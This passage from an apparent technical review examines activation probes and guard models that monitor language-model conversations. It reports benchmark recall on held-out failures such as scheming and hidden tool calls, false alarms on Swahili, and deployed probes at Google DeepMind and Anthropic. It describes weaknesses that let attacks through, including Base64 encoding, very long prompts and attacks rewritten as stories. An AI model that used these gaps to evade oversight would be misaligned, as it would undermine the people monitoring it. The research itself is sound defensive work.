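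Fine-tuning also changes the activations that the novelty detector uses. The 44.8% average came from distances between the guard's own last-token activations. Feng and colleagues got an average of 39.4%, barely above the guard alone, when they used last-token activations from the original pretrained model, and their best version using that model reached 40.0%. The pretrained-model figures are probably a better guide to how much distance would help a probe on a frozen model, although a frozen chat model might do better than a pretrained one.

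The comparison also weakens the claim that the method used no new data. The rule for λ used none, but the main results use the best of six versions of the distance, and their results differed mostly on the held-out failures. On known failures, the best version led the next by 0.2 points, so an operator would have had little basis for choosing it.

### Harmless inputs that are new

To measure the cost of flagging novelty, Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard alone flagged none of them.

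| Monitor | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| Guard alone | 0.0% |
| Guard with perplexity | 10.9% |
| Guard with Mahalanobis distance | 98.4% |
| Guard with both | 97.8% |
| Guard with Mahalanobis distance, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 7.6% |

The monitor with the Mahalanobis distance flagged nearly every harmless Swahili conversation and missed 98% of the insecure code. Changing the language evidently moved the activations much further than making the code insecure did. Perplexity achieved about 70% of the Mahalanobis distance's gain in average recall with far fewer false alarms, but a test on one language is too little evidence to prefer it in general.

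A 1% false positive rate on familiar data is a poor guide to the number of false alarms after traffic changes. Suppose a service handles a million harmless conversations a day, and 10,000 of them start arriving in an unfamiliar language. If the monitor flags 98.4% of these, daily false alarms roughly double, from 10,000 to nearly 20,000.

Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data reduced the false positive rate on Swahili to 7.6% and left average recall at 44.8%. So few examples can be enough because they greatly increase the variance in the direction that separates Swahili from the familiar data. For example, if 10,000 familiar activations have a standard deviation of 1 in some direction and Swahili activations lie 100 away, adding 20 Swahili activations raises the variance from 1 to about 21. The squared distance of the next Swahili conversation, which is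 divided by the variance, then falls from 10,000 to about 480.

Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can easily remove false alarms once they verify that the inputs are harmless. That seems right for a large group of similar inputs, but somebody has to review examples from each new group first. Until then, the detector can't distinguish a new language from a new attack. Twenty examples also wouldn't cover a mixture of many different rare inputs.

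The repair has another drawback, because a harmful conversation in Swahili would also look more familiar. Detecting it would then depend mainly on the guard, and MOOD contains no harmful Swahili conversations to test this. The guard flagged none of the harmless ones, but this may be either because it can distinguish them from harmful ones or because it rarely flags anything in Swahili.

Other work has found similar drawbacks. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) fitted a distance-based detector to 200 harmless examples, aiming for a 10% false positive rate. In tests with hidden triggers, the actual rate was 12.5% to 15.7%, which they attribute to the small sample. They also found that a general set of instructions did not work as reference data for email or questions about code, so an operator needs harmless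 examples from each setting.

A novelty alarm can also start a new round of training instead of blocking the input. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) built a small guard that works this way. They had found that an existing guard, LlamaGuard-8B, caught 72% of plainly worded unsafe prompts but only 12% once the prompts were encoded in Base64. Their guard needed a median of two updates to reach its best performance on a new attack, but it had already been trained to separate familiar prompts from sample jailbreaks, so it started with some examples of novelty. The updates also need correct labels, because a guard trained to treat every unfamiliar prompt as an attack would learn to block harmless prompts in unfamiliar languages such as Swahili.

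### More guards, larger guards and more varied training

Feng and colleagues also tried improving the guard itself. They trained five guards and used the highest of their five scores, hoping that at least one would react to a new failure. This lowered the published average from 38.8% to 37.1% on Gemma 2 9B and raised it from 32.0% to 33.5% on Qwen2.5 7B. The guards' outputs were highly correlated, as one would expect from similar models trained on much of the same data.

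Larger guards did somewhat better, with the published average in the Qwen2.5 family rising from 29.3% at 1.5 billion parameters to 36.0% at 32 billion. Adding both novelty scores raised the smallest guard to 36.7%, slightly above the largest guard alone, which is about 20 times its size. The largest guard was still better on known failures, at 88.6% compared with 84.2%.

The trend was less clear for Gemma. With both novelty scores, the average fell from 45.7% at 9 billion parameters to 40.8% at 27 billion. Feng and colleagues suspect that the training settings did not suit the largest model. Larger guards did no better on insecure code, on which all six guards had a recall of 0.0% without novelty scores.

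More varied training data helped more than either. For each held-out failure, Feng and colleagues trained a single guard on the original data plus the other six failures. They compared it with six separate guards, each trained on the original data plus one of those six failures, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six guards flagged it. Both arrangements benefit when two kinds of failure resemble each other, so an advantage for the single guard would suggest that variety itself helps. The table shows recall for Gemma 2 9B.

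| Held-out failure | Any of six guards | One guard trained on all six others |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Missing tools | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| Average | 47.0% | 51.8% |

Variety clearly helped with scheming and hidden tool calls, but made little difference or slightly hurt performance elsewhere. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on varied data alone. However, the comparison somewhat favours the six guards over the single guard, because six guards with a 1% false positive rate each could together flag up to 6% of safe conversations.

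The single guard's average of 51.8% is also well above the 39.2% that the original guard reached with both novelty scores. Part of this advantage arises because the set contains two similar kinds of tool deception, so training on one helps with the other. Labels for related failures evidently help when they exist. Neither approach caught more than 2% of the insecure code.

### Probes in deployed systems

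Probes in deployed systems mostly detect misuse rather than falsehood. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Its findings informed the probes that now run in user-facing versions of Gemini. The most difficult distribution shift was in prompt length. The researchers trained the probes on short prompts, then tested them on attacks hidden in prompts filled with computer code, some close to a million tokens long.

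| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| The same, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest weighted average over any ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Sum of 20 single-token maxima | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |

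As with novelty scores, averaging over a long text hides a small signal, while taking the highest single-token score produces false alarms. The researchers chose a probe that uses the highest-scoring window of ten tokens. It performed nearly as well as a probe trained on long prompts, which took 22 times the resources to train.

This repair worked because the researchers knew to expect long prompts and could build examples to test it. The selected probe still missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories and 26% of attacks spread over several turns, although its training data included multi-turn attacks.

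The Gemini study uses two thresholds to handle doubtful cases. The system accepts prompts whose probe score is below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a larger language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide. But if an unfamiliar attack scores below the lower threshold, the system accepts it without sending it to the larger model.

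Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, uses a similar design. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a linear probe that screens every exchange for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When the probe's score is high enough, a fine-tuned guard also reads the exchange, and the final score is

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × guard score

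In a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% to the guard, and the combined score would have refused 0.05%. Because the probe's threshold is low, it can still flag some attacks that score lower than familiar ones. Human testers then spent about 1,700 hours looking for ways past the system and found one serious vulnerability in roughly 198,000 attempts. This is a demanding test of shifted inputs because the testers were free to invent new attacks, but it covers only one subject.

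The probe and the guard complemented each other, unlike the five guards in MOOD. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores on attempted attacks correlated less with the guard's than two guards' scores did with each other. Combining two kinds of classifier may therefore be more useful than combining several of the same kind, even when all learn from similar labels.

Neither system, as described, includes a novelty detector, and the false alarm rates may be part of the reason. A refusal rate of 0.05% is a tenth of the strictest false positive rate in the MOOD tests, and distance already added little at that rate. Anthropic describes a cruder way to allow for unexpected requests in Claude Fable 5, whose classifiers block requests unless they look very clearly safe. The company accepts that this wider "safety margin" also blocks some harmless requests. Fortune (2026) reported that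 the company has also used probes against cyber misuse.

Reports from other systems are more encouraging about shifts that developers can anticipate. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) found that probes trained on synthetic conversations generalised well to varied real ones. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes probes that find personal information in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. For privacy reasons, the team trained them only on synthetic messages. Probes on sparse autoencoder features kept much more of their recall on real messages than probes on raw activations did, although earlier studies had mostly found no such advantage. The team also split every message into pieces of at most 128 tokens, which avoids much of the difficulty with length.

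A deployed probe can also fail because the model it monitors changes. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) treats this as a routine maintenance problem, since a probe trained on one version of a model often stays in place after developers fine-tune or compress the model. Small numerical differences between servers matter less. Khatri (2026) found in *Same Probe, Different Numbers* that they changed some individual verdicts but left the ranking of inputs intact.

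Detecting model updates that damage a probe raises the same difficulty as detecting harmful inputs. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that a general check for distribution shift caught most of the damaging updates but also raised an alarm for about half of the harmless ones. A check on the probe's ranking missed most of the damaging updates. A better check was to measure the probe's false positive rate, at its existing threshold, on a trusted set of harmless prompts. An operator can do this after every update without examples of new attacks, but it doesn't measure how many new attacks the probe would miss.
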